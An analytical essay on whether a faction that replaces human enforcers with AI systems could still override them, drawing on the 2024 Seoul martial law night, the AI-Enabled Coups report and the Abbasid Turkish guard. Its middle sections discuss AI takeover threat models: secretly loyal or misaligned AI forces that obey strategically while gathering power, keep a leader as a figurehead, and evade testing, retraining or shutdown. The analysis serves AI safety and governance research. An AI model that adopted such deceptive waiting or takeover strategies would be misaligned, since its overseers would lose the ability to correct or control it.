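# Irreversible dependence after a faction replaces human enforcers with AI

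## How rulers depend on the people who enforce their orders

A ruling group is irreversibly dependent on AI enforcers when it has replaced its soldiers, police and officials with AI systems and can no longer stop or replace those systems if they disobey. No group has yet fully replaced its human enforcers. The worry starts from the fact that rulers have long depended on other people to carry out their orders. A president can sign a decree alone, but somebody else has to close the road, make the arrest and guard the prisoner.

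A faction is a small group that holds or seeks control of a state or a comparable organisation. Its enforcers carry out its orders by force or by administration. They can be soldiers, police, intelligence staff and officials, or AI systems doing the same work. Human enforcers are both useful and dangerous to a faction, because they have their own consciences, ambitions and friends, and a general strong enough to protect a ruler may well be strong enough to depose one. A faction that dismantles its army, police and bureaucracy and relies on AI systems instead removes these potential rivals, but it also loses the people it would send against the AI systems if they stopped obeying.

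### Opinion and force

The classic account of why no ruler governs alone comes from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government*. Hume starts from a puzzle: the many submit to the few, although the many have the greater force. The few must therefore rest their power on what people believe, and Hume insists that this goes for tyrants too. A sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive unarmed subjects about like cattle, but he must have led his "mamalukes, or prætorian bands, like men, by their opinion". (The mamluks were Egypt's slave soldiers, and the praetorians the emperor's guard.)

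Hume's "opinion" includes not only approval but also the belief that the present government is about as advantageous as any other that people could easily get, and the belief that the ruler has a right to power. Hume treats fear and reward as secondary because both depend on opinion. A guard who serves for money must already expect the ruler to be able to pay. Fear of a tyrant depends on opinion because his own "bodily force can reach but a small way", and any further power he has rests on our own opinion or on "the presumed opinion of others".

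A soldier who privately despises the ruler will still obey if he expects his comrades to obey, and to punish him if he does not. So a ruler facing one mutinous regiment can send another against it, provided the second regiment expects the rest of the army to obey. Some rulers divide armed force among rival bodies so that none can overthrow them alone, an arrangement known as counterbalancing. But once soldiers begin to suspect that nobody else will obey, the threat of punishment no longer makes them obey.

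### Seoul, December 2024

Both halves of this dependence appeared in South Korea. At 22:27 on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly, the one body that could vote to end it. The Constitutional Court later reviewed his orders in the judgment that removed him from office (available in English as Korea Pro's *Full text*, 2025). Police sealed off the parliament, and some lawmakers climbed the walls to get in. Soldiers came by helicopter and broke windows. Yoon told the special forces to "break down the doors and drag out the people inside" before enough members had gathered for a vote. They did not manage it, and at 01:02 the lawmakers voted to lift martial law.

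People at many levels of the chain of command had slowed the orders. Won (2025) names them in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who controlled the airspace over Seoul, refused the helicopters entry three times because nobody would clearly explain the purpose of the flight. At the Defense Counterintelligence Command, the legal director and all six of her colleagues objected to an order to seize the election commission's servers. Soldiers who went to the commission stalled, some by eating instant noodles at a nearby convenience store, according to The Korea Times (2024), and left without any servers.

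How long all this delayed the troops is less certain than retellings suggest. Won puts the helicopters' delay at 40 minutes. Kang and Kim (2026), in *On the day martial law was declared*, used the radio transcript and found a hold of about 12 minutes, from 22:59 to 23:11. Even counting from the first refusal, which Won puts at 22:46, the helicopters waited 25 minutes for clearance. The transcript also shows a second load of troops landing at 01:14, twelve minutes too late to affect the vote, after slow boarding at their base.

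Higher up, most commanders did what Yoon wanted. In September 2026 a Seoul court sentenced five of them to between nine and eighteen years in prison for sending troops and organising arrest teams, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). One of the five, special forces chief Kwak Jong-keun, sent his men to parliament but said within days that he had defied the order to drag lawmakers out, as reported in Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024).

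Colonel Cho Sung-hyun is even harder to classify. Won counts him among those who refused orders, but *조성현 대령의 그날, ‘공’과 ‘과’ 무엇이 앞서는가* (한겨레21, 2026) gives a more mixed account. Cho sent counter-terrorism troops to parliament. By his own testimony, he then did not pass on the order to remove lawmakers, asked his commander to reconsider it, and kept a later party of fifty waiting at a bridge. He received a medal for this in 2025. In August 2026 a special counsel charged him with taking part in the insurrection, alleging that he had told the party at the bridge to go in and pull people out (최, *홍장원·조성현도 내란 가담"…종합특검, 58명 기소*, 2026). His trial opened that November (이데일리, *'회군 지시' 조성현 사건 재판부 "이렇게 하면 안돼" 특검 질타*, 2026). The national police chief's record is also in doubt. Won credits him with ignoring the arrest list, but Newsday reported that the Constitutional Court removed him for carrying out orders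 he knew to be unlawful.

*Who do the soldiers stand for?*, a column from Asia News Network, argues that Yoon would probably have succeeded without the foot-dragging. The Constitutional Court was more careful. It held that the quick vote was possible only because of "public resistance and the passive execution of duties by the military and police", which also credits the crowds outside. The court's account fits the record better, because refusal that night was mostly partial and came mostly from the middle ranks.

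The following month, police and investigators went to arrest Yoon himself, and an official appearing before a parliamentary committee defended the decision not to use soldiers to block the warrant, Asia Business Daily reported. A court sentenced Yoon to life in prison in February 2026, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's special counsel concludes 180-day probe into ex-President Yoon, key officials* (2026).

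### Nominal and enforceable control

Yoon remained president throughout that night, so he had nominal control, the recognised right to give orders. But he turned out to lack enforceable control, the ability to impose an order on enforcers who resist it.

The theoretical root of this distinction lies in the economics of the firm. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate formal authority, "the right to decide", from real authority, "the effective control over decisions". In their model a boss and a subordinate have to pick one project from several that look identical at first. Each can put effort into investigating. The boss learns what the projects are worth with probability E, the subordinate with probability e. If the boss knows, she picks her own favourite. If she does not know and he does, she approves whatever he recommends, since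 a blind choice would probably be worse for her. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability

(1 − E) × e

Suppose a boss has time to understand one decision in five, and her subordinate understands nine in ten. She settles the 20 per cent she understands. Without disobeying her, he settles those that only he understands, which make up 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent. In the remaining 8 per cent, neither knows enough to act. Overwork and urgency both reduce the share she understands and shift more decisions to him. How much she loses as a result depends on how closely their aims match, because his favourite project gives her, on average, only a fraction of the benefit she would get from her own.

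Aghion and Tirole's model covers whether a boss notices disobedience but not whether she has the force to stop it, which is a large gap when the model is applied to rulers. They assume that a boss with formal authority "can always reverse her subordinate's decision", so that she loses control only by knowing too little. That is reasonable for a company, which has courts and police behind it. But a ruler whose own police disobey may know exactly what they are doing and be unable to stop them.

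A footnote in the same paper comes closer to Hume's view. It quotes the economist Herbert Simon, who defined a boss's authority as the worker's permission for the boss to choose what the worker does. Simon said workers generally give this permission only within an "area of acceptance". By Kwak's own account, his area included sending troops to parliament but not dragging out the members.

Years of obedience are therefore weak evidence that a ruler can enforce orders. A ruler whose orders all happen to fall within the enforcers' area of acceptance and a ruler who could crush any refusal will both look all-powerful until the enforcers refuse an order. If the first ruler then gives way, and continues to do so, that ruler becomes a figurehead who keeps the title while the enforcers make the decisions.

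### The five conditions of an override

Overriding enforcers means stopping, replacing or redirecting them despite their resistance. A faction can do this only if five conditions hold at once.

1. The faction must notice the disobedience. Open mutiny is easy to see. Soldiers who lose an hour over noodles are not, especially if the officers who write the reports are the ones stalling. This is the part of the problem that Aghion and Tirole's model describes.
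2. It must reach its remaining forces by a channel that the disobedient enforcers do not run. Yoon had no difficulty here. He telephoned the police chief six times, and he rang the head of the Capital Defense Command three times in about four minutes, by 한겨레21's account. A ruler whose calls go through the mutineers' own switchboard is in a much worse position.
3. It must have enough force to prevail, or else custody of the supplies that the enforcers need. Whoever holds the fuel can ground a helicopter without firing at it.
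4. It must have people willing to obey it. This is where Yoon failed. He had the troops, the weapons and the telephone numbers, and too few people who would finish the job.
5. It must be able to survive without the enforcers afterwards. A ruler who defeats the only people able to run the payroll and the border posts may not enjoy the victory for long.

The fifth condition depends on fallback capacity, meaning people, skills and equipment that can do the enforcers' work, or disable the enforcers, without the enforcers' help. Fallback capacity matters even when nobody fights, because it affects the faction's outside option, which is what it would have left if bargaining with its enforcers failed. A faction with no fallback capacity has a poor outside option, so it is vulnerable to what economists call hold-up, in which its enforcers extract concessions because they know it cannot replace them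 in time.

Strength in four of the conditions does not make up for weakness in the fifth. Suppose a president learns within minutes that the palace guard has stopped obeying, and has a private radio link to a loyal armoured brigade. The brigade outnumbers the guard and could take over all its duties, but the guard controls the depot that holds the brigade's fuel, so the tanks cannot move.

A faction can lose these conditions slowly. It might close a training school one year and a regional headquarters the next. Each step is easy to take but makes reversal a little harder, a pattern known as a ratchet. The faction reaches a point of no return when it can neither override its enforcers nor rebuild the means to do so in time, and it may pass that point without any event to mark it.

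### When the enforcers are machines

Most writing about AI and state power considers this dependence from the citizen's side. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from the research group Forethought, gives the South Korean officers as its example and warns that a government staffed by AI systems would have no officials or soldiers left who could "refuse or slow-roll" an unlawful order. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that states have served human interests partly because they could not run without human labour, and that people underrate this effect because "we have never seen its absence".

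The same warnings might make AI enforcers attractive to a faction. An AI system with singular loyalty, which obeys one person or small group above law and institution, would fly a mission whatever its purpose. But the faction would be relying on that loyalty being real. If the system were instead misaligned, with goals that differ from those its controllers intended, the faction would need to override it. The faction would have sent a colonel to retake the airfield, but it has dismissed him, the same officer who might have held up its helicopters.

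The fourth condition seems the most likely to fail when AI replaces human enforcers, because it is the only one that mentions people. The others could fail too. AI systems that have taken over the work of an army and a civil service may also write the reports, carry the messages and guard the depots, and there may be no people left who know how to run the payroll. It is an open question which of the five conditions a faction can keep.

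## AI forces loyal to one leader, and who would end up in control

How many of the five conditions survive depends a good deal on the motive for automating. A ministry that automates its payroll to save money will probably keep a few of the old clerks for a while, but a leader who automates because the clerks might refuse orders has a reason to keep none of them. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar that Forethought published in April 2025, gives the fullest account of a leader who wants nobody left to refuse.

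"AI-Enabled Coups" describes how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a state. It mainly covers the danger to everyone else, and only briefly whether the leader would really be in charge afterwards. When that question came up again in an online discussion of the report, Lukas Finnveden, a co-author, remarked on how little a coup leader could do to check the AI.

Davidson and colleagues assume AI much more capable than any available when they wrote. These systems beat top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers, and can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. The robots matter most here because some enforcement, such as staffing a roadblock, requires a physical presence.

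### Loyalty to a person

A leader has to earn a human soldier's allegiance and can lose it. The main risk the report describes is that a developer could build AI systems loyal only to one leader, whose orders they would put above the law. This loyalty can be open. The report separately discusses "secret loyalty", where a system appears to serve the army or the state while working for someone else.

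Davidson and colleagues expect pressure for AI in armies and ministries to follow the law, and plenty of scrutiny, so they do not expect it to be loyal to one leader by default. But a head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so a request that the AI obey him sounds proper. He may want this obedience for everyday reasons long before he considers a coup.

Rules for a law-abiding robot are also hard to write. The president and the courts may disagree about what the law is, or the robot may have too little information to determine whether an order is legal. Colonel Kim faced that problem in Seoul when he held up the helicopters. A developer would have to decide in advance when a robot should do the same, and an army might not want a robot that did it often.

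In the report's military scenario, officials buy AI-controlled robots to replace human soldiers as tension with a rival power rises. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. Everyone is in a hurry, and the developers train the system to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority when they conflict. As a result, the robots will carry out illegal orders in some circumstances, including orders that help a coup, even if nobody planned for this.

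A leader could also try to persuade the robots afterwards. If he alone had a very capable AI adviser, he could have it search for arguments that they would accept. Davidson and colleagues give the example of robots that follow the letter of the law and so accept a loophole that no human officer would take seriously.

A leader would not need many loyal AI forces to seize power. According to the report, coups succeeded with 60 troops in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and with ten soldiers in Ghana in 1981, because the rest of the army stayed out of it. A leader could therefore take power while most of his army was still human, and replace his human enforcers with AI later to keep it.

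A leader who came to power with human supporters could later replace all of them with loyal AI, "including their closest allies", and do whatever he wanted. The authors expect this to give a new ruler an "unprecedentedly stable and unaccountable grip on power".

AI forces loyal to one leader are bad for the rest of his faction even if the AI works perfectly. Suppose a dozen conspirators seize a government with machines that obey only one of them. The other eleven have helped build a force that they cannot override and that can operate without them. They may be the first people to learn that belonging to the faction gives them no control over its army.

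For the leader, the stability depends on the AI systems being truly loyal. The report's introduction describes how people who had failed to align their AI without realizing it might attempt a coup with systems that only pretended to share their aims. It says such coups "might well temporarily succeed", until the AI systems took power for themselves.

The report's longest scenario shows how hard it would be for the leader to notice that AI forces were secretly loyal to someone else. In it, the fictional Nathan Reeves heads a US government project to develop superintelligence. He gradually replaces his human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, then orders them to build a hidden loyalty to himself into every later system. No outside organisation can detect this loyalty. The armed forces deploy the systems, and one day combat robots surround the White House on Reeves's orders.

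Reeves cannot be sure that the hidden loyalty is to him, because his AI workforce wrote it and he has dismissed the people who might have checked the work. If the workforce had instead written in a loyalty to itself, the security tests would also have found nothing, and the robots might still have surrounded the White House when he asked.

### Why a coup leader cannot easily check the AI

In an online discussion of whether a human coup might be the lesser evil, some argued that a coup might prevent an AI takeover if it ended the race between AI developers. Finnveden doubted this, because anyone attempting such a coup would also make it very easy for a misaligned AI to seize power for itself. The leader would have to trust the AI to carry out the coup, and "can't easily use humans to control the AIs at the same time", because most people would oppose what the leader was doing.

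Developers and armies ordinarily use staff to check their AI systems. Engineers read the logs, testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and someone controls access to the server room. A coup leader who used the same staff would have to either tell them what the machines were for or hide it from them. Better inspectors would pose a greater risk to the plot, because an inspector who could discover that the robots secretly planned to ignore the leader would probably also discover their orders to arrest the parliament, and might well warn it.

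The point is strongest for a secret coup in a settled democracy, where nearly everyone would object. It is weaker for a popular strongman, who could find plenty of willing technicians, and weaker still for a regime that already has its own security service. Those rulers could have people check the machines. But these people are also potential rivals, and a ruler who automates to get rid of rivals will be tempted to dismiss them.

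### What it would prove if the AI handed over power

Finnveden concluded that if the AI could keep the state for itself but handed it to the leader anyway, that would suggest "alignment was going pretty well" and that an AI takeover had been fairly unlikely all along.

Another participant did not think the evidence was that strong, and asked why anyone would expect a misaligned AI that had found it convenient to take over the United States through humans "to immediately cease to find humans useful at that point". It might keep using them while it gathered more power. The leader would then be a figurehead, much as some ninth-century Abbasid caliphs were under their Turkish guards.

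Finnveden largely granted this ("Yeah, I suppose") and said the disagreement was partly about definitions. Suppose the AI systems are practically certain to end up in control, but for now they keep a leader who believes he is in charge, because that is convenient for international politics. This could be called a human takeover or an AI takeover, and Finnveden thought the choice made no practical difference to how much human coups reduce the chance of an AI takeover. That seems right for forecasting, as long as the case is counted only once, but the distinction would presumably matter to the leader.

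A calculation shows what the dispute turns on. Its figures are purely illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the AI is misaligned. Suppose also that an aligned AI always hands power to the leader, and that a misaligned AI does so with probability p, because it finds him useful. Once the AI has handed over power, the chance that it is misaligned is

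0.3p / (0.3p + 0.7)

In Finnveden's scenario, the AI is aligned in 700 of every thousand coups, and the leader gets his power. In the other 300 it is misaligned. If a misaligned AI hands over power only 10 per cent of the time, 30 of those leaders also get it. Of the 730 leaders who then believe they have won, 30, or about 4 per cent, are wrong. A leader in this scenario might reasonably feel secure.

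Suppose 1,000 leaders each face a 30 per cent chance that their AI is misaligned, and that aligned AIs always hand over power. If misaligned AIs do so 90 per cent of the time, 970 leaders will be satisfied, and 270 of them, about 28 per cent, will be figureheads. Receiving power therefore lowers a leader's estimate of the chance of misalignment only from 30 to about 28 per cent. So the dispute is about p, the chance that a misaligned AI would find it worthwhile to keep the leader on.

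There are reasons to think p would be high just after a coup. In another thread in *All of Lukas Finnveden's Comments + Replies*, Finnveden noted that an AI might need to keep some people loyal early in a takeover, to do physical jobs for which it lacked good enough robots. A human head of state would also be useful to it, because foreign governments would deal with him and citizens who would fight a machine might obey a president. The AI's obedience in the first months would therefore be weak evidence of its loyalty, but that is when the leader is likely to decide whether he still needs his generals.

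Once machines can do everything, a misaligned AI may become less likely to obey the leader because it has less use for him. If the AI still obeys, that should be stronger evidence that it is loyal. But it may also lose very little by keeping him as a figurehead. If he mostly orders parades and the arrest of people the AI does not care about, his orders all fall within what Herbert Simon called the area of acceptance, the range of orders a subordinate is willing to follow, and obeying them does not show loyalty. He would learn more from an order that a misaligned AI would badly want to refuse, such as an order to let an independent team retrain it, but giving that order is risky because he has no means of enforcing it.

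Ten years of obedience may be little better evidence that an AI is aligned than one year, because a misaligned AI with a good reason to wait before disobeying this year will probably have the same reason next year. If a misaligned AI instead had an independent 90 per cent chance of obeying each year, ten years of obedience would lower the 30 per cent probability that the AI is misaligned to about 13 per cent.

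The participant who raised the figurehead possibility also suggested that the prior of 30 per cent may be too low. A country in which such a coup can succeed has presumably neglected precautions that would also have helped against misaligned AI, such as good security and independent audits of the systems. If the prior were 60 per cent, the two results would be about 13 and 57 per cent, and in the worse case the leader would more likely than not be a figurehead. On balance the critic's argument is stronger, at least for the period soon after a coup, because Finnveden's inference requires a misaligned AI to grab power at the first opportunity, and a capable one would have little reason to hurry.

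### The argument in steps

The case for irreversible dependence can now be set out as four premises and a conclusion.

1. A faction replaces its soldiers, police and officials with AI systems, and dismisses the people it could have sent against those systems.
2. The systems may be misaligned, and the faction cannot rule this out by watching them obey, because a misaligned system may have good reasons to obey for the time being.
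3. If the systems stop obeying, the faction can override them only if all five conditions of an override hold. By dismissing its people it has failed the one that calls for people willing to obey, and probably some of the others.
4. The faction cannot recruit, train and equip new people in time, least of all while the systems that run the police and the payroll are working against it.
5. The faction therefore has nominal control only. Its orders take effect for as long as the AI systems go on carrying them out.

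The conclusion is only that the leader's rule would depend on AI systems he could neither check nor compel. This is a weaker claim than a prediction of revolt. The systems might obey him for the rest of his life, and he might die believing that he ruled.

Some of the premises are more certain than others. A leader may stop halfway through the replacement and keep a human brigade, in which case the argument would not apply. History can help estimate how long rebuilding a human force would take, since states have dismissed whole armies before and then wanted them back. The chance that the AI is misaligned is the hardest of these to quantify.

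### Objections

A leader whose AI is aligned loses nothing by being unable to override it, because an aligned AI never needs overriding. On the illustrative figures, the AI is aligned in 70 of every 100 coups. But the leader has to decide whether to dismiss his army before he knows whether his AI is aligned.

Someone else could also take control of an aligned force. Davidson and colleagues warn that if one project's AI designs most of an army's machines, the machines may share weaknesses that let a single attacker take over many at once. The leader would then face a hostile army, even though its original loyalty was genuine. Loyalty to a small group also doesn't settle whom the force should obey when members disagree and give opposite orders.

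A second objection is that nobody would stage a coup with visibly misaligned AI. Davidson and colleagues agree that this is less likely. But a leader who rejects visibly misaligned systems is left with those that are either aligned or good at hiding their misalignment, and a leader in a hurry will not have screened very carefully.

It is unclear whether the leader could reliably screen his AI systems for unintended aims. The report says that, when it was published, AI systems could already be trained to deceive users about their intentions, but that such deception was basic and easy to discover. It predicts that deception will become much harder to find as AI improves, though detection might keep up because testers can try a system on a vast range of inputs, examine its internal activity and search its training data for signs of tampering. The report discusses outsiders looking for a loyalty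 that somebody planted on purpose. A leader looking for an aim that nobody intended would face much the same task, but would have no culprit to question. If he had dismissed his specialists, he would also have to ask an AI what the tests had found.

AI enforcers could have motives to overthrow a leader even though they draw no wages. Human guards have overthrown rulers over pay, and replacing them with machines removes that motive but not others. A misaligned AI has, by definition, goals that its controllers did not intend, and control of a state would be useful for many goals, even if the AI did not want power for its own sake.

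*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) treats the same difference between soldiers and machines as a reason for worry, because nobody can punish an AI or inspire it to loyalty. If so, a faction that automates gives up two traditional ways of keeping an army obedient. But training may replace both. A developer can train against disobedience until it becomes rare, and can try to instil something like devotion.

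Training can make an AI less likely to disobey, but it gives the faction no control over a system that refuses to be retrained. A ruler can court-martial a mutinous regiment with the help of the others, but to retrain a mutinous AI, someone has to get into the data centre, take the system offline and replace it with a different version. The faction can do that only if it is already able to override the system.

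A leader might not be able to use other machines against a disloyal AI force. Hume's tyrant could turn one regiment on another because the regiments were made up of different men. Davidson and colleagues point out that an entire AI workforce might consist of copies of one system, or of systems that the same AI researchers had designed, so the second regiment would probably have the same faults as the first. Buying from several independent suppliers, as the report recommends for other reasons, would help, provided that the suppliers' systems did not all learn from each other and somebody could still tell which systems were deceptive.

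The most practical objection is that machines, unlike human soldiers, can be switched off. A robot army needs power, parts and computing, and a leader who kept control of these supplies could stop a mutiny without winning a battle. Some AI systems have resisted shutdown in tests, but a system trying to resist would still need the physical means to do it.

If AI replaced all the human enforcers, the leader might struggle to shut the machines down by cutting their power. The machines would guard the power stations and also serve as the police watching for anyone planning to get in. The leader would need people at the switch who knew how to use it, would obey him, and could not easily be stopped by the machines. Cutting the power might also shut down the hospitals and the tax office.

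The leader could set up a crew in advance that is able to switch off his AI army. But that crew could also depose him, or demand concessions for not doing so, and he automated the army to get rid of people with that kind of power. He might divide the job among several crews that distrust one another, as rulers have often done with regiments, but he would then be employing many people again.

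## The Abbasid caliphs and their Turkish guard, 833 to 945

Al-Mu'tasim, who became caliph in 833, distrusted his army and replaced it with men who were supposed to be loyal only to him. The caliphs claimed to lead all Muslims, and his dynasty, the Abbasids, governed an empire that reached from North Africa to Central Asia. By the time he became caliph, he had been acquiring Turkish soldiers from Central Asia for almost twenty years. Some were prisoners of war, and he bought others from private owners. One of these soldiers, Wasif, had been an armourer in a Baghdad household.

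Unlike the existing army, the Turkish soldiers had no relatives in Baghdad and no faction at court. The core of that army was descended from the soldiers of Khurasan, a region in and beyond north-eastern Iran, who had put the Abbasids on the throne in 750. These descendants had backed the losing brother in a civil war in the 810s, and al-Mu'tasim and his predecessor replaced most of them.

Historians disagree about how far the newcomers were slaves. Matthew Gordon calls them military slaves in his history of the guard, *The Breaking of a Thousand Swords*. In a review of the book, Schull (2004) objects that the Arabic sources call them *mawali*, which Schull takes to mean free Muslims, and that they drew salaries and held high office. Either way, they relied on al-Mu'tasim for their pay, houses and families, since he supplied slave women for them to have children with.

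In 836 al-Mu'tasim moved the capital up the Tigris to a new city, Samarra, because the Turks and the people of Baghdad kept fighting. He kept the Turks apart from other people, perhaps for his own safety. If so, Joel Kraemer thinks the plan "certainly backfired", because isolation probably helped the Turks to consolidate their power. Kraemer translated *Incipient Decline*, a volume of al-Tabari's chronicle. That volume and the later ones are the main source for what happened at Samarra. Al-Tabari, born in 839, lived through most of the events and questioned people who had seen them, including singers and palace servants.

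For years the danger was hard to see because the guard kept succeeding. When a province rebelled, the caliph often sent a local commander or an Arab officer first. These men generally failed, and he then sent a Turkish general, who restored order. Kraemer reads these distant campaigns as a sign of the caliph's authority, and they were, but they also showed that he had nobody else who could put down the revolts.

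A caliph could still remove a single general who was away from his men. Around 849 al-Mutawakkil, a son of al-Mu'tasim, had the Turkish commander Itakh seized and killed in Baghdad. The narrator of the episode in al-Tabari believed this could never have happened in Samarra, where Itakh's soldiers would have killed his opponents if he had asked.

### The murder of al-Mutawakkil

Al-Mutawakkil tried several times to free himself from his Turkish guards. In 858 he moved his court to Damascus, apparently to escape them, but the climate was bad and the Turkish troops mutinied over pay, so he came back. In October 861 he ordered his clerks to draw up letters confiscating Wasif's estates in Iran and giving them to a favourite. Wasif heard about the letters and confirmed that the order was genuine.

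The caliph was also humiliating his son and heir, al-Muntasir, who was on good terms with the Turkish officers. At a drinking party the caliph had a companion cuff al-Muntasir on the back of the neck and announced that he had disinherited him. Some of al-Tabari's informants said that the caliph planned to have al-Muntasir, Wasif and other Turkish commanders killed on Thursday 12 December. The assassins came for the caliph two days earlier, on the Tuesday night. This story deserves some suspicion, since the killers could use it to plead self-defence, but the letters about Wasif's estates had given him good reason to believe it.

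Al-Mutawakkil's murder was easy because his own guards carried it out. Bugha the Younger, a Turkish officer, sent most of the dinner guests to their rooms and locked every door except the one to the riverbank. Another of the caliph's sons, the eighteen-year-old Abu Ahmad, was going to the privy when he met the assassins, who had drawn their swords, and shouted at them. When al-Mutawakkil looked up and asked what was going on, Bugha told him it was the night patrol.

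### Five caliphs in nine years

After the murder, the commanders had a new reason to control the succession, since the dead caliph's other sons might avenge him. When al-Muntasir died within months, they refused to consider his brothers. The next volume of the chronicle, al-Tabari's *The Crisis of the 'Abbasid Caliphate* (English translation, 1985), includes an account in which the senior general, Bugha the Elder, objected to choosing a weak man. He wanted a caliph "whom we fear and respect", because under a caliph who feared them the commanders would compete among themselves and kill one another. His colleagues persuaded him to give way. His prediction proved right, but only after his death that August.

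| Caliph | Reign | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| al-Mutawakkil | 847–861 | Turkish officers killed him |
| al-Muntasir | 861–862 | He fell ill and died; some suspected the commanders of poisoning him |
| al-Musta'in | 862–866 | He abdicated after a civil war, and his successor had him killed |
| al-Mu'tazz | 866–869 | The guard deposed him over pay, and he died in custody within days |
| al-Muhtadi | 869–870 | Turkish soldiers captured and killed him |

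A verse from the period describes "a caliph in a cage, between Wasif and Bugha", who repeats what the two men tell him like a parrot. Wasif and Bugha were not secure either. In 865 they fled to Baghdad with al-Musta'in, while the rest of the Turks chose al-Mu'tazz as a rival caliph and besieged the city. Al-Mu'tazz later had Bugha the Younger executed, but gained little, because other commanders took over and the troops still wanted their pay.

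Al-Mu'tazz did not have the money. George Saliba, the translator of al-Tabari's volume, notes that a year of government had come to cost as much as two years of land tax from the whole realm. New caliphs customarily gave the soldiers ten months' pay, but al-Mu'tazz could afford only two. Fighting over pay in the capital also kept the government from collecting the provincial taxes that funded it. By 869 the guard could remove a caliph almost at will, but none of the caliphs it appointed could pay its wages.

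### The soldiers' offer to al-Muhtadi

Al-Muhtadi, the last of the five, had a real chance of regaining control because the interests of the guard's commanders and their men had by then diverged. According to Schull's summary, Gordon distinguishes between leaders who had spent years in Baghdad and absorbed its customs, and more recent arrivals from the steppe. The men's wages were late, while their leaders had estates and palaces.

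*The Revolt of the Zanj* (Tabari and Waines, 1992, translated by Waines) follows the crisis almost day by day. In January 870 ordinary soldiers heard that their commanders meant to depose al-Muhtadi. They sent word that they would kill the commanders if anyone harmed him in any way. They complained that land grants to the commanders had damaged the tax revenue, and that bonuses and payments to people who did not belong on the payroll had used up most of what was left. They wanted their pay every two months, an end to the land grants and a return to an older system of small units. They also asked the caliph to put one of his brothers, or at least someone from outside the guard, in charge of the army.

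The soldiers were offering al-Muhtadi what he most needed, armed men who would obey him against their own officers. By the day after their first message, about 4,000 of them had gathered. Al-Muhtadi approved their demands in his own hand and promised to choose a brother or someone else suitable to command them, but did not do so at once. By Friday the soldiers had split. Some cared mainly about their overdue pay, others wanted the caliph's brothers in command, and a smaller group wanted the return of Salih, a commander who had gone into hiding. They finally agreed to leave the army under its present command until Salih appeared, but began quarrelling again after walking about seventy metres.

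That summer al-Muhtadi tried to divide the commanders instead. In one version of the story, he wrote secretly to a general named Bayakbak, ordering him to take over the army of Musa, the son of Bugha the Elder, and to kill Musa or bring him back in chains. Bayakbak showed Musa the letter and said that it looked like "a plot against the lot of us", and that the caliph might later treat Bayakbak the same way. The two then planned to kill al-Muhtadi.

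When Bayakbak came to the palace, the caliph al-Muhtadi had him beheaded and ordered an officer to throw the head to Bayakbak's followers. An adviser had told al-Muhtadi that this had once quieted the followers of a general who had grown too powerful, but it enraged Bayakbak's men. Al-Muhtadi called out his other regiments, which came from North Africa and other parts of Central Asia, along with some Turks who had stayed loyal. Estimates of the Turkish dead on the first day ranged from 1,000 to 4,000. The next day about 10,000 Turks gathered against him, and the Turks on his own side joined them. He fled through the streets, sword in hand, calling on the people to help their caliph, and tried to escape across the rooftops before soldiers caught him. Al-Tabari records other versions of the plot, but in those too the Turks defeat the caliph's other regiments and hunt him down.

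### Which condition failed first

Of the five conditions for overriding enforcers, the ability to survive without them seems to have failed first, probably by the 850s. Al-Mutawakkil could kill Itakh, but he had no other army able to do what the Turks did in the provinces. The guard still obeyed him, so he probably had not yet run out of people willing to carry out his orders. In Seoul in 2024, by contrast, President Yoon ran short of willing people first.

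Next, the caliphs failed to keep their letters secret. The letters about Wasif's estates leaked in 861, and in 870 the letter to Bayakbak was passed straight to the man it targeted. The caliphs had less trouble noticing danger. In January 870 al-Muhtadi heard that the commanders were discussing his removal, put on his sword and told them to their faces that he knew.

The caliphs lost force and willing people last, and al-Muhtadi had some of both until his final battle. His other regiments were a form of counterbalancing, but they were too weak to beat the Turks once the Turks united. Earlier caliphs could have built up these regiments, but only while the guard was obedient and winning wars. Another army would have looked like a waste of money then, and the guard might have taken it as a threat.

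### The recovery under al-Muwaffaq

The guard next chose al-Mu'tamid, another son of the murdered al-Mutawakkil, despite its old fear of revenge. Al-Mu'tamid reigned for 22 years and died a natural death. Real power went to his brother Abu Ahmad, better known by his title al-Muwaffaq, the young man who had shouted at the assassins in 861.

Al-Muwaffaq commanded the army himself, which was close to what the soldiers had asked for in January. The officers knew him because he had led the Samarran side in the civil war. He made an ally of Musa, the strongest commander, and left him in a powerful position until Musa died in 877. This gave Musa no reason to revolt, and it worked better than al-Muhtadi's attempt to get rid of him. Waines dates the end of the anarchy to when the Turkish leaders "felt more secure of their position" (foreword to Tabari and Waines).

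The two men also had common enemies. The Zanj revolt, which drew in many enslaved Africans, had begun in southern Iraq in 869 and lasted until 883. In 876 Ya'qub, who had conquered much of Iran, marched on Baghdad. Al-Muwaffaq and Musa defeated him together. If either enemy had won, there might have been no treasury left to pay the guard. The wars also killed many Turkish commanders and soldiers, and the survivors grew old.

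Al-Muwaffaq's son, al-Mu'tadid, became caliph in 892 and held real power. The caliphs had lost and regained control of their guard within about thirty years. The recovery was only partial, because they had lost their hold on several provinces, and al-Mu'tamid had spent his whole reign as a figurehead for his brother al-Muwaffaq. Still, it is evidence against the claim that a ruler who loses control of his enforcers can never regain it. But al-Muwaffaq succeeded mainly by bargaining and never had to defeat the whole guard.

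### The Buyids and the use of a figurehead

The recovery did not last. After 908 the treasury ran short again and army commanders fought for control of the government. In 945 the Buyids, a family of soldiers from the mountains south of the Caspian Sea, took Baghdad. Within weeks they deposed the caliph and replaced him with his cousin.

The Buyids were Shi'ites and had little religious reason to respect a Sunni caliph, but they kept one because most of their subjects recognised him and his formal approval made their own rule look lawful. His name stayed on the coins and in the Friday prayers while the Buyids ran the army and collected the taxes. Some caliphs did regain real power in Iraq, but not until the twelfth century.

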